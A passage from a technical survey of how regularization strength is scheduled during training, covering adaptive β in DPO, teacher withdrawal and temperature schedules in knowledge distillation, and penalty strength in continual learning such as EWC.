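Chai does not say whether the annealed β rose or fell. Of the two judges, one gave DualLoop-DPO about 91% of the wins in comparisons with β-DPO and ε-DPO, and the other gave it about 64%. On a safety test, all the DPO versions did worse than the untrained model, and DualLoop-DPO won only 30.5% of its comparisons with that model.

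DualLoop-DPO's 86% win rate over the constant-β model is surprising, because the two did about equally well against the untrained model. In an earlier test on 50 prompts, the model trained at a constant β = 0.2 beat the untrained model in 92% of comparisons according to one judge and 84% according to the other. The constant β may also have been too low, since 0.2 was both the best and the highest of the three values Chai tried. With β_base at 0.1, the fast loop sets β above 0.2 whenever H is above 0.25.

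### Feedback compared with fixed curves

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, give a better-specified comparison with annealing. Their controller holds the average implied reward gap near a target z*:

β ← β exp( −0.1 (βm − z*) )

With z* = 0.4, β falls in proportion as m grows, which keeps the average pair's preference probability near 0.60. The method was tested by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model and measuring its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

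| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO, constant β | 19.2 |
| β-DPO | 16.6 |
| ε-DPO | 19.6 |
| Linear schedule | 19.7 |
| Cosine schedule | 19.1 |
| Exponential schedule | 20.3 |
| LSC-DPO | 22.7 |

The scores typically have standard errors of 1.0 to 1.2 points. On this model β-DPO did worse than a constant β, and ε-DPO's advantage nearly disappeared. On a Qwen model, ε-DPO beat DPO by 2.2 points while β-DPO was again slightly worse. Qu and colleagues used the recommended settings for each method, which may not suit these models.

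β presumably fell along the three fixed curves, because the constant-β run finished with an average βm of about 0.65, above the controller's target. The curves started and ended at the same β as LSC-DPO, so all four runs had the same final objective, and the gap of 2.4 to 3.6 points may be due to the schedule. But the learning rate also followed a cosine curve and was very low by the end, so the shared final β had little influence on the models.

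The starting β had a large effect even when feedback later corrected it. LSC-DPO scored 22.7% when β started at 0.01 and 15.2% when it started at 0.8, although the preference probabilities later became similar. The high initial β had weakened the early gradients. When Qu and colleagues lowered z* to compensate, the score for the 0.8 start rose to 19.7%, recovering much of the loss.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, tested a falling β on Mistral-7B. One group of models trained at β = 0.01 for 200 steps. Another trained at 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for 200 more. Over five seeds, the average score on three logic questions was 0.29 for the first group and −0.12 for the second, where a positive score means the model favours the correct answers. Pollanen calls this hysteresis, meaning that the effect of the earlier β persists. But the second group trained for twice as long,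 and the comparison included no group that spent all 400 steps at 0.01, so longer training alone could have lowered the scores.

### Gains at equal divergence

An adaptive β may improve a model only because it lets the model move further from the reference, which a lower constant β or a different learning rate could also do. Kruzhilov shows that this effect can be large. Two DPO runs, one at β = 0.01 and the other at β = 0.02 with half the learning rate, had nearly identical validation losses, but their divergences from the reference differed by a factor of about three and their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points. None of the adaptive methods above improved on DPO by that much on this benchmark, though the judges and models differed.

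Only Lee and colleagues directly test whether the gains persist at equal divergence. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model at four initial values of β and plotted win rate against divergence. ε-DPO did better than TR-DPO at the same divergence. Against ordinary DPO, they claim only a higher best score, which could come from a larger divergence. In their Llama 3 runs, a larger ε also made both divergence and win rate rise faster. It remains unknown whether the gains from β-DPO and DualLoop-DPO would persist at equal divergence.

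### Reading one reward from many strengths

If β changes over time but is the same for every pair at each step, the log ratios still define a reward up to its scale. The final β gives the right scale if training converges after the last change. Otherwise, the scale has to be fitted to held-out preferences, as in the reward-recovery test described later.

Using different strengths for different pairs causes a more serious problem. Suppose people's preferences reflect a reward that is 1 point higher for answer A than for B, and 1 point higher for B than for C. If β is 0.1 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second, the best log-ratio gaps are 10 and 5. Under any single β, the model's implied reward difference between A and B is then twice that between B and C. A comparison of A with C at β = 0.1 would require a gap of 20, but the other two gaps add up to 15, so no policy fits all three comparisons.

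A single reward can still fit all the pairs if the different strengths reflect real differences in noise. In Kruzhilov's formula β = λ/s, the penalty λ can stay constant while s varies between pairs. If the labels for A and B really are twice as noisy as those for B and C, the gaps of 10 and 5 correctly show that the reward difference between A and B is twice that between B and C.

*SP^2DPO* (2026) sets the strength β for each pair according to the meaning and reliability of the preference, and *MixDPO* (2026) treats β as a random quantity that varies across a population. β-DPO and ε-DPO instead derive β from the model's current state, so the same pair can get different strengths at different steps even though its label and the people who gave it are the same.

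## Withdrawing the teacher in distillation

When distillation also uses correct labels, training can drop the teacher partway through and continue on the labels alone. Any influence the teacher has on the finished student then comes from the earlier part of training.

### The target is a mixture

For one training example, let t(k) be the teacher's probability for class k, y(k) the label's and s(k) the student's. At a temperature of 1, the distillation loss from the first section is

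loss = −α Σ t(k) log s(k) − (1 − α) Σ y(k) log s(k)

Both sums contain log s(k), so they combine into one:

loss = −Σ m(k) log s(k), where m(k) = α t(k) + (1 − α) y(k)

This is the cross-entropy with the mixture m, which is lowest when the student matches m. Suppose the label gives the correct class a probability of 1, while the teacher gives it 0.7 and the other two classes 0.2 and 0.1.

| α | Correct class | First wrong class | Second wrong class |
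|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering α moves the target in a straight line from the teacher to the label. The two wrong classes keep the teacher's ratio of 2 to 1 for every α above zero, but the target loses that ratio at α = 0. The derivation needs forward KL. Reverse KL toward a one-hot label would be infinite for any student that gave a wrong class some probability.

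A teacher's mistake changes which class has the highest target in the mixture only if α is large enough. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 and a wrong class 0.8, the wrong class has the higher target only when α is above 1/1.7, or about 0.59. When α is 0.5 or less, no teacher mistake can do this, because the label contributes at least half of the target.

### How fast labels erase the teacher's preferences

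Suppose the student has copied the teacher in the table exactly when α drops to zero. Under gradient flow on the student's logits θ,

dθ_k/dt = y(k) − s(k)

so for two wrong classes i and j,

d/dt log( s(i)/s(j) ) = s(j) − s(i)

The more probable wrong class loses probability faster, and the ratio between the two moves toward 1.

| Time since withdrawal | Correct class | First wrong class | Second wrong class | Ratio |
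|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.044 | 0.029 | 1.5 |
| 52 | 0.987 | 0.0071 | 0.0056 | 1.25 |
| 673 | 0.999 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 1.1 |

A student that started with equal probabilities and trained only on labels would keep a ratio of 1. The teacher's influence therefore fades in this model, but more and more slowly, because the gradient shrinks as the student becomes confident.

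A real network shares its weights across examples, so the teacher can also affect how the student treats inputs it has never seen. The training labels don't determine this, since many networks fit them and differ on other inputs. Only experiments can show whether an early teacher improves accuracy on new examples.

### Teacher annealing

In *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, Clark and colleagues (2019) lowered α linearly from 1 to 0 throughout training, a schedule they called teacher annealing. They reasoned that the teacher's probabilities are a richer signal than labels early on, but that a student that only imitates may never do much better than its teacher. They fine-tuned one BERT language model on eight tasks from the GLUE benchmark at once, using as teachers eight models of the same size, each trained on a single task.

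| Training of the multi-task student | α | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0 | 85.5 |
| Teacher only | 1 | 85.5 |
| Constant mixture | 0.5 | 85.7 |
| Teacher annealing | 1 to 0 | 86.0 |

The scores are medians over at least 20 random seeds, an unusually large number, and the advantage of annealing over both constant settings with a teacher is statistically significant. The labels-only student and the annealed student have the same final objective, so the half-point difference between them is a schedule effect as defined in the first section, though a small one.

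The constant mixture is also a useful control, because α averages 0.5 when it falls linearly from 1 to 0. The teacher's overall share is exactly the same in both runs only if the learning rate is constant. If the learning rate also fell linearly to zero, as is common when fine-tuning BERT, the teacher's share in the annealed run, weighted by learning rate, would have been two thirds.

α reached zero only at the very end, and with a tenth of training left it was still 0.1. There was no phase on labels alone, so the result leaves open how long the benefit would survive one.

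The annealed student also beat its teachers, which averaged 84.0, but most of that lead came from training on several tasks together. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, the single-task teacher scored 70.4 and the annealed student scored 82.8. The labels-only student already scored 82.1, because the mixture includes a much larger, closely related task.

### Stopping distillation early

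Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, removed the teacher in one step. They had noticed that distillation into ResNet-18, a small image classifier, raised validation accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection at first but lowered it toward the end. They suspected that the small network could not fit both the teacher and the labels, and that imitating the teacher was reducing its accuracy on the labels. The table gives error rates in percent. Without a teacher, the student's error was 30.24%.

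| Teacher | Teacher's own error | Student, teacher kept to the end | Student, teacher removed early |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 30.24 | 30.57 | 29.01 |
| ResNet-34 | 26.70 | 30.79 | 29.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.85 | 30.95 | 29.35 |

Every student that kept its teacher until the end of training did worse than a student trained without one. When the teacher was removed early, every student beat that baseline by 0.9 to 1.2 points. These students and the baseline finished training on the same labels-only loss, so the gap is a lasting effect of the teacher. The validation set has 50,000 images, so the sampling error of each figure is about 0.2 points.

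The gap between the last two columns is larger, about 1.6 points, but those runs have different final objectives, and part of the gap comes simply from ending on the loss that matters for the test.

The training losses mostly support the capacity explanation. Removing the teacher early lowered the final loss on the labels from about 0.146 to 0.123 in all three cases. With the two larger teachers, the students also ended further from the teacher, as expected if the two losses trade off. With the ResNet-18 teacher, however, the distillation loss also fell, from 2.916 to 2.234, which a simple trade-off does not explain.

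The best teacher was the least accurate one, a network with the same architecture as the student, so its benefit can hardly have come from extra information about the images. Soft targets may act as a regularizer early in training, much as weight decay did in the critical-period experiments, but Cho and Hariharan did not test when during training the teacher helped most.

They also tried replacing the teacher instead of removing it. Each student taught the next, which resembles a reference reset. After five generations on small images, a ResNet-8 had an error of 13.5%, compared with 12.6% for the same network trained without a teacher. A larger network's error fell from 6.4% to 6.1%. Clark and colleagues likewise found no significant gain from further rounds.

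### Gradual fades and late peaks

Zhou, Zhuge and colleagues (2020), in *Channel Distillation*, considered stopping distillation outright too abrupt, so they let the teacher's weight decay exponentially. Their student imitates how strongly each channel in the teacher's intermediate layers responds, on average, to an image. Adding the decay lowered a ResNet-18's error on ImageNet from 28.26% to 27.61%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it lowered a ResNet-50's error from 19.49% to 18.63%, below its teacher's 19.09%.

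Only the channel term's weight decreased during training, while a separate term for imitating the teacher's correct outputs kept its full weight. The ablation also lacks a run with a small constant weight on the channel term, so the gain may come from a weaker pull rather than a falling one. Ordinary distillation from a ResNet-34 lowered the student's error from 30.43% to 29.50% here, although it had raised the error in Cho and Hariharan's experiments. Whether keeping the teacher until the end of training harms the student evidently depends on the training setup.

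A direct comparison of shapes comes from spoken commands. Cho, Kwak and colleagues (2020), in *Speech to Text Adaptation*, trained a speech model to imitate a BERT model that had read the transcripts. They compared three schedules for the teacher's weight:

- exp(1 − t) in epoch t, which gives 1, 0.37, 0.14 and so on;
- a triangle that rises from zero to 0.1 halfway through training and returns to zero;
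- the student's current error rate on the batch, which falls as the student improves.

| Training data | No teacher | Exponential fade | Mid-training peak | Error-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| 10% | 2.04 | 1.88 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that using the teacher early and then withdrawing it works best when data are scarce. With all the data, a schedule in which the teacher's weight peaked mid-training did slightly better. The schedules' test error rates differ by at most 0.13 percentage points, and their total teacher weight also differs, so the ranking is weak evidence about timing.

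A teacher's weight may need to start low when the teacher is still learning. In *Look Backward and Forward* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022), a translation decoder that writes right to left teaches one that writes left to right while both train. The distillation weight is λ(1 − λ), where λ stays at 1 for the first w steps and then equals w divided by the current step. With w = 30,000, the weight is zero until step 30,000, peaks at 0.25 at step 60,000 and would be 0.09 at step 300,000. The rise gives the teacher time to learn, and the fall lets the left-to-right decoder rely more on the true translations.

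### Temperature schedules

The temperature T is a second quantity to schedule in distillation. It divides the logits before they become probabilities, so a higher T gives a flatter distribution. At T = 4, the teacher's probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26. The usual loss applies the same T to the student and multiplies the teacher term by T².

If the loss contains only the imitation term and the student can match the teacher exactly, T does not affect the optimum, because two models with equal softened outputs also have equal outputs at T = 1. When the loss also includes labels, T does affect the optimum. Suppose a two-class problem has α = 0.5, and the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 while the label gives it 1. The student's optimal probability for that class is then 0.85 at T = 1 and 0.83 at T = 4. Without the T² factor, it would be 0.96 at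 T = 4, because raising the temperature would also weaken the teacher's influence. A temperature schedule therefore changes the target even when α is constant, and lowering T to 1 does not remove the teacher from the loss.

*Annealing Knowledge Distillation* (Jafari and colleagues, 2021) combines a temperature schedule with full withdrawal of the teacher. In the first stage, the student matches the teacher's logits under a squared-error loss while the temperature falls from a maximum to 1. Starting with softened outputs is meant to give a small network an easier first target. In the second stage, the student trains on labels alone.

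*Dynamic Temperature Scheduler for Knowledge Distillation* (Islam, Ahad and colleagues, 2025) tested this two-stage method on six teacher–student pairs with CIFAR-100. In every pair, its accuracy was lower than the one they list for the student alone, for example 67.8% against 70.4% for a VGG8 network. Islam, Ahad and colleagues developed a competing method, so their results are weak evidence against the two-stage method.

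Their own scheduler lowers the temperature along a cosine curve and scales it by the gap between the student's and teacher's losses on the labels. They argue that a high temperature late in training makes the gradient vanish, but the T² factor in their loss prevents this. With that factor, the gradient is T times the difference between the softened outputs, and the difference shrinks only like 1/T. It is also unclear how much the scheduler responds to feedback. The pseudocode uses the scaling factor only when it exceeds 1. That cannot happen while the student's loss is above the teacher's, so during that time the temperature follows a fixed curve.

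The scheduler raised the accuracy of ordinary distillation on CIFAR-100 by 0.1 to 2.4 points, but the baselines were weak. In four of five pairs with different architectures, the student trained with the scheduler still scored below the accuracy listed for the same student trained without a teacher. Results on language tasks were mixed. A small GPT-2 model improved from 14.9 to 16.2 on one instruction test and dropped from 21.9 to 21.5 on another. Isolating the effect of the temperature's path during training would require a baseline that holds the temperature constant at the schedule's last value.

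In an earlier study, *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) found that temperature annealing could help or hurt, depending on what the student had to learn. They distilled 100 image classifiers into one network. When the student learned only the ensemble's average prediction, annealing made classification worse, and a constant temperature of 2.5 worked best of the four values they tried. They do not report how much accuracy fell.

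They also trained students to reproduce the whole spread of the 100 predictions, so that each student would show where the classifiers disagree. Annealing the temperature was essential here. The ensemble's predictions on training images are nearly certain, while an untrained student's distribution is centred on equal probabilities, so the two barely overlap and the KL divergence is hard to minimize. A high temperature brings them closer together. On CIFAR-10, the temperature stayed at 10 for 30 epochs, fell to 1 over the next 30 and remained there for the last 30.

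Malinin and colleagues varied the starting temperature from 1 to 20 and found that training succeeded only when it was about 5 or higher. All runs had the same final objective, so this large difference came from the schedule. The schedule matters here because the final objective is hard to train on from a random start, which is not a problem in ordinary distillation.

### Withdrawing a teacher from reinforcement learning

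A reward can also take over from the teacher. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, train models on mathematics with GRPO and a reward for correct answers, and add a teacher that comments on every token. The teacher is the current model itself with the correct solution in its prompt, so this reference moves throughout training. The loss is

loss = GRPO loss + λ × (sum of KL(teacher ∥ student) over selected tokens) / (number of all tokens)

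Li and colleagues compare three ways of removing the teacher. With a sudden switch, the model trains first on the teacher alone and then on the reward alone. With a falling weight, the teacher is applied to every token while its weight λ is lowered to zero. With falling coverage, λ stays at 1 while the teacher is applied to progressively fewer tokens. In their main setup, coverage is complete for the first 10 steps, falls linearly to zero by step 78 and stays there until step 96.

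To choose the tokens, the method splits the teacher's gradient on each token's logits into parts parallel and perpendicular to the reward gradient. If the parallel part points against the reward gradient, the token ranks low and the method stops using the teacher on it early. The other tokens are ranked by the size of the perpendicular part, which rescaling the reward gradient could not reproduce.

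The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-8B on three mathematics competitions, averaged over 12 attempts per problem.

| Training | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no teacher | 89.36 | 74.72 | 65.83 | 76.64 |
| Sudden switch | 89.06 | 75.28 | 67.78 | 77.37 |
| Falling weight | 89.66 | 72.22 | 66.39 | 76.09 |
| Falling coverage, random tokens | 89.66 | 75.28 | 66.67 | 77.20 |
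| Falling coverage, ranked tokens | 89.66 | 76.11 | 71.11 | 78.96 |

All five runs end by training on the reward alone. Ranked coverage scores 2.87 points higher than the falling weight and 1.59 points higher than the sudden switch. Li and colleagues attribute this to keeping the most useful guidance at full strength, whereas a falling weight weakens it along with guidance that conflicts with the reward. The random-token run supports part of this explanation, because shrinking coverage at random instead of by rank gained little over GRPO.

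They also warn that their schedule comparisons do not control for total teacher exposure or training cost. Even if one run's weight followed the same curve as another run's coverage, the two would not match in practice, because halving λ halves every token's teacher gradient, whereas keeping the highest-ranked half of the tokens can preserve much more than half of the total.

The size of the advantage is uncertain too. Most of it comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, so the 3.33-point lead over the sudden switch there is equivalent to one problem. Li and colleagues tried seven coverage schedules with the same ranking. The one in the table scored highest, and the other six averaged between 77.02 and 78.03. Extending full coverage from 10 to 20 steps lowered the average by 1.70 points, more than the gap between ranked coverage and the switch. The mean over all seven schedules is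 77.8, which is 0.4 points above the switch and 1.7 above the falling weight.

Another way to withdraw the teacher is to shorten a hint. Li and colleagues describe a method called UFT, which starts each response with part of a reference solution and reduces that part until the model works without help. UFT averaged 77.12 in the same test.

### Changing the direction of the pull

On-policy distillation often has no labels or reward besides the teacher, so removing the teacher would end training. The direction of the KL divergence can still change. *SEAD* (Lee, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) moves from mostly forward KL to reverse KL by lowering the weight on forward KL from 0.8 to 0 along a cosine curve. Forward KL is meant to keep the student open to the teacher's alternatives while the student is weak, and reverse KL is meant to narrow the student's choices later. Another reason to use forward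 KL first is that reverse KL barely corrects tokens the student almost never produces, as the first section noted.

Any weighted sum of the two divergences is zero only when the student matches the teacher. If the student can match the teacher exactly, the schedule therefore changes only the path training takes to that match. A smaller student can only approximate the teacher, and its final objective is reverse KL, which determines the approximation it is trained toward.

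SEAD has two other parts. One skips tokens on which both models are confident and chooses the KL direction for the rest by how uncertain each model is. The other introduces problems from easy to hard. Lee and colleagues tested every combination of the parts with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Other parts in use | Average without annealing | Average with annealing | Difference |
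|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.18 | 59.40 | 0.22 |
| Token selection | 59.50 | 63.70 | 4.20 |
| Easy-to-hard order | 63.38 | 63.97 | 0.59 |
| Both | 63.42 | 64.00 | 0.58 |

The first row best isolates the effect of the schedule, because the baseline uses reverse KL throughout and the annealed run ends with it. The difference of 0.22 points is negligible, and on AIME 2025 the annealed model was 1.7 points worse.

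Lee and colleagues interpret the 4.20-point jump as a synergy between annealing and token selection. That interpretation depends heavily on the score of 59.50 for token selection alone. The model trained with token selection alone matches the baseline to the last digit on five of the six benchmarks, which would be surprising for two separately trained models and may be a reporting error.

The schedule is also ambiguous. In one description, the loss on tokens where the teacher is uncertain mixes forward KL with reverse KL, but the written loss only multiplies forward KL by the falling weight. Under the written loss, nothing pulls those tokens toward the teacher by the end of training, so the method would partly withdraw the teacher after all.

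## Strength of the pull across a sequence of tasks

When a network learns tasks one after another, the strength of the pull can change from task to task as well as from step to step. The pull is meant to protect performance on earlier tasks. Training on new data often damages that performance, because the new loss doesn't include the old data and training changes any weight if doing so helps with the new task. Researchers call this forgetting and measure it as the rise in loss, or the fall in accuracy, on earlier tasks after training on later ones.

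### How elastic weight consolidation approximates a KL penalty

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), whose formula appears in the first section, makes it costly to move the parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. Let θ* be the parameters that solved the old task and Δ a later change to them. The old loss has no slope at θ*, so it rises by about ½ ΔᵀHΔ, where H is its matrix of second derivatives. The KL approximation from the first section has the same form, and it comes from a second-order expansion:

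KL( p_θ* ∥ p_θ*+Δ ) ≈ −Δᵀ E[∇ log p] − ½ Δᵀ E[∇² log p] Δ = ½ ΔᵀFΔ

The averages are over outputs drawn from the old model. The average gradient is zero because probabilities sum to one, and the negative of the average second derivative is the Fisher matrix F. If the old model's probabilities match the data, F equals H, so the same quantity measures both the drift in outputs and the forgetting.

The approximation is reliable only for small parameter changes. In a two-class model whose only parameter is the log-odds of the correct class, F = p(1 − p). Moving the log-odds from 0 to 0.5 gives a KL divergence of 0.031 by both the approximation and the exact formula. But if the log-odds fall from 5, where the model is 99.3% certain, to 0, where it is guessing, the exact divergence is 0.65 and the approximation gives only 0.08.

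Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, attribute much of EWC's poor performance to such confident models. They say EWC estimates F from squared gradients for the correct label, which here gives (1 − p)², or about 0.00004, instead of 0.0066. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore gets almost no protection. To fix this, they reverse the sign of the logits before computing the gradients, so that confident correct answers produce large importance values, but these values no longer approximate a KL divergence.

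### Why the pull grows at a constant λ

When each earlier task contributes its own penalty, the sum for any one parameter is again a quadratic:

Σ (λ/2) F_j (θ − θ_j)² = (λ/2) (Σ F_j) (θ − θ̄)² + constant

Here θ_j is the solution after task j, and θ̄ is the average of these solutions weighted by F_j. Suppose λF_j equals the curvature of the new task's loss for every j. The second task then moves the parameter halfway from θ̄ to its own optimum, the third task a third of the way, and the tenth a tenth, so the pull strengthens with each task even though λ is constant.

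Separate penalties also count early tasks more than once, because each solution is already a compromise with the tasks before it. After four tasks in this example, the parameter is an average of the four optima with weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/4. A single penalty that sums the F_j and is centred on the latest solution gives each task a weight of 1/4, as training on all four together would.

The importance values can grow too. Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *Layers Matter*, trained a ResNet-50 image classifier with EWC on ten tasks in turn. The largest curvature of the loss in its last convolutional stage was 21 after the first task and 3,201 after the tenth. EWC uses the diagonal of F, which is a different measure, but this growth suggests that the same λ can produce a very different pull late in a sequence.

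Online EWC, a later variant, keeps one running total S and discounts it before adding each new task:

S ← γS + F_new

If F is the same for every task, S levels off at F/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the limit is 10F, so in the example above a new task always moves the parameter at least an eleventh of the way to that task's optimum. A task's share of the total halves about every 6.6 tasks. The network can keep learning new tasks, but the oldest ones gradually lose their protection.

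### Regression, where strength affects the speed

Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, study a case in which the pull does not accumulate. For each task t, with data X_t and y_t, the learner minimizes

½ ‖X_t w − y_t‖² + (λ_t/2) ‖w − w_(t−1)‖²

The reference is always the latest solution, so any increase in strength has to come from λ_t. The tasks are assumed to be realizable, meaning that one set of weights w* solves them all exactly, and to arrive in random order with repeats.

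In a direction where the task's loss has curvature s, the solution moves a fraction s/(s + λ_t) of the way to w*. Raising λ_t therefore works like lowering a learning rate, except that each step uses a whole task instead of a training example. The proof shows that this correspondence is exact by rewriting each task as one gradient step on a modified loss.

Let D be the distance from the starting weights to w*, and R the largest norm of any task's data matrix. After k tasks, they bound the expected loss, averaged over all tasks, for two choices of strength:

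- With a fixed λ = R²(ln k − 1), the loss is at most 5D²R² ln k / k.
- With a rising λ_t = (13R²/3)(k + 1)/(k − t + 2), the loss is at most 20D²R²/(k + 1).

No algorithm can improve on the order of 1/k in the worst case, so the rising schedule is optimal up to a constant. For 100 tasks, the two choices look like this (the movement is for a direction with curvature R²):

| Task | Fixed λ/R² | Movement toward w* | Rising λ/R² | Movement toward w* |
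|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 22% | 4.3 | 19% |
| 51 | 3.6 | 22% | 8.6 | 10% |
| 91 | 3.6 | 22% | 40 | 2% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 22% | 219 | 0.5% |

Most of the increase comes near the end, when a large step for one task could undo progress on the others.

The theorem does not prove that a fixed strength is worse, because both results are upper bounds and a sharper analysis might remove the factor of ln k. The rising schedule has the smaller bound only from 51 tasks onward. Since the loss before any training is at most D²R²/2, neither bound guarantees improvement for sequences shorter than about 36 tasks. Both the fixed strength and the rising schedule require knowing k in advance. Levinstein and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

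For any sequence of positive strengths, the learner approaches the same joint solution, the one closest to its starting point. This is because every update is a combination of rows of the data matrices, and such updates cannot reach any other joint solution from that starting point. The schedule affects only how fast the learner gets there.

### Classification, where strength affects the endpoint

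Linear classification behaves differently. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2023) assumes that some linear classifier classifies every example in every task correctly. With weights w, the loss on an example x with label y = ±1 is exp(−y w·x), and training on each task runs to convergence with a penalty on distance from the previous task's solution.

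Scaling up a correct classifier always lowers this loss, so without a penalty the weights would grow forever. With a weak penalty their length is roughly proportional to ln(1/λ). For a single weight, minimizing exp(−w) + ½λw² requires exp(−w) = λw, or w = ln(1/λ) − ln w. The predictions depend only on the direction of the weights. As all the strengths go to zero, Evron and colleagues prove that this direction follows

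w_t = P_t( c_t w_(t−1) ), with c_t = lim ( ln λ_(t−1) / ln λ_t )

P_t maps a point to the nearest weights that satisfy y w·x ≥ 1 for every example in task t. The factor c_t appears because the old solution's length is of order ln(1/λ_(t−1)), while the scale for the new task is ln(1/λ_t).

Suppose task 1 has one example, (1, 0), and task 2 has one, (−0.6, 0.8), both with label +1. If training starts from zero, the first solution is w_1 = (1, 0), and the second is (c, 0) + (1 + 0.6c)(−0.6, 0.8).

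| Strength in task 1 | Strength in task 2 | c | w_2 | First example afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √λ | λ | 0.5 | (−0.28, 1.04) | Wrong |
| λ | λ | 1 | (0.04, 1.28) | Barely right |
| λ² | λ | 2 | (0.68, 1.76) | Right |

All three runs use the same strength in task 2, and every strength goes to zero with λ. The classifiers still approach different directions, and one of them forgets the first task. A weaker penalty in task 1 lets the weights grow larger, so they have more influence when task 2 begins.

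This affects the endpoint, because each task has already converged and more training would not remove the effect. Repeating the tasks does not help either. Evron and colleagues construct two tasks that alternate forever while the strength falls as λ, λ², λ⁴ and so on. If the shortest weight vector that solves both tasks has length 2, the learner stays about 1.15 away from the nearest joint solution. At a constant strength, that distance shrinks exponentially to zero. If the strength instead rises steeply, the weights can become more than twice as long as the shortest joint solution, which never happens at a constant strength.

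The earlier strengths affect the final solution even though each task's loss is convex. Training on a convex loss normally reaches the same solution whatever the schedule, but here the last loss uses the previous task's solution as its reference, and that solution depends on the earlier strengths. The first section's definition of a schedule effect requires equal final references, so under that definition this is an effect of the reference. The distinction has little practical use in a sequence of tasks, since nobody chooses the reference separately.

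The theorem needs very steep schedules. Multiplying λ by ten at each task leaves c at 1 in the limit, so it has no effect there. It might still matter a little at realistic strengths, because going from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ gives a ratio of 1.2, though the limit formula is only rough at those values. Evron and colleagues illustrate falling strengths with simulations that go from 10⁻³² down to 10⁻¹⁰²⁴.

Regression and classification also differ when the penalty uses Fisher weights, as EWC does. In realizable linear regression, weighting the penalty by the sum of the full Fisher matrices from earlier tasks prevents forgetting entirely. The outputs are linear in the parameters, so the quadratic penalty exactly measures how far the outputs on earlier tasks move. Some solution to the new task leaves all those outputs unchanged and has zero penalty, so any positive λ works equally well. For classification,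 Evron and colleagues give an example with two orthogonal inputs in which the Fisher matrix is a multiple of the identity, so the penalty treats all directions alike and forgetting occurs.

### Experiments on λ

Liu and Chang compared EWC, online EWC and their own variant on CIFAR-100. They divided the classes into equal groups, which a ResNet-18 learned one after another without stored examples. The table gives the final accuracy, in percent, over all 100 classes.

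| Method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 17.8 | 10.6 | 5.5 |
| Online EWC | 26.1 | 17.5 | 11.5 |
| EWC with reversed logits | 46.9 | 29.4 | 18.0 |

A network that could perform only its last task would score at most 20%, 10% or 5%, so plain EWC retained almost nothing from earlier tasks. Online EWC did better in every column, but this does not show that discounting helps. The advantage may come from accumulating importance over all tasks, whereas plain EWC, as Liu and Chang describe it, estimates importance from the previous task's data alone.

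They also tested their variant of EWC on the ten-task version with values of λ from 1,000 to 50,000, keeping λ constant within each run. Average accuracy peaked at a λ of about 10,000 to 20,000 and then declined gradually, and they conclude that the method is not sensitive to λ. The best value depends on the scale of the importance estimates, so it does not carry over to other versions of EWC.

Moser and colleagues varied the strength across layers instead of over time. To second order, and ignoring interactions between layers, forgetting is at most ½ Σ s_ℓ ‖Δ_ℓ‖², where Δ_ℓ is the change in layer ℓ and s_ℓ is the largest curvature of the old loss within that layer. They derived that the strength in each layer should be proportional to s_ℓ. In a pretrained ResNet-50, s_ℓ was about 134 times larger in the most sensitive early stage than in the final layer, so a uniform strength appeared far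 from ideal.

Following this prescription exactly made the results worse. The table shows average accuracy in percent on ten CIFAR-100 tasks. Each method was run with its best overall strength and three random seeds.

| Strength across layers | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 55.5 | 45.3 |
| Proportional to s_ℓ, measured once on one batch | 51.0 | 33.0 |
| Proportional to s_ℓ, measured once on three batches | 57.5 | 33.0 |
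| Proportional to s_ℓ, measured again at each task | 57.0 | 46.2 |
| Proportional to √s_ℓ, measured again at each task | 58.9 | 46.0 |

Moser and colleagues suggest that the literal rule protects the most sensitive layers too much and relies on noisy measurements. The ResNet-18 results support the point about noise, since the rule did worse than uniform strength until measurements were averaged over three batches, and then did better. The literal rule also did best at the weakest overall strength tested, 50, so a weaker one might have narrowed the gap.

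They consider changes in curvature during the sequence a secondary cause, but for ResNet-50 the evidence suggests that these changes are the main cause. Remeasuring s_ℓ at each task restored the lost accuracy, whereas compressing the original measurements never beat a uniform strength. This is some evidence for adjusting the pull between tasks, though accuracy varied by several points across seeds and the final advantage over uniform strength was less than one point.

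EWC worked better in their test on text. They trained a BERT model on five classification data sets in turn, with a separate output layer for each. Without a penalty, average accuracy was 62.4% and accuracy on earlier tasks dropped by 15.8 points. A constant, uniform λ of 10,000 raised the average to 72.8% and reduced the drop to 2.7 points. This was the strongest penalty they tried on text. On both ResNets, uniform EWC did best with a λ of 200, the weakest value in that comparison.

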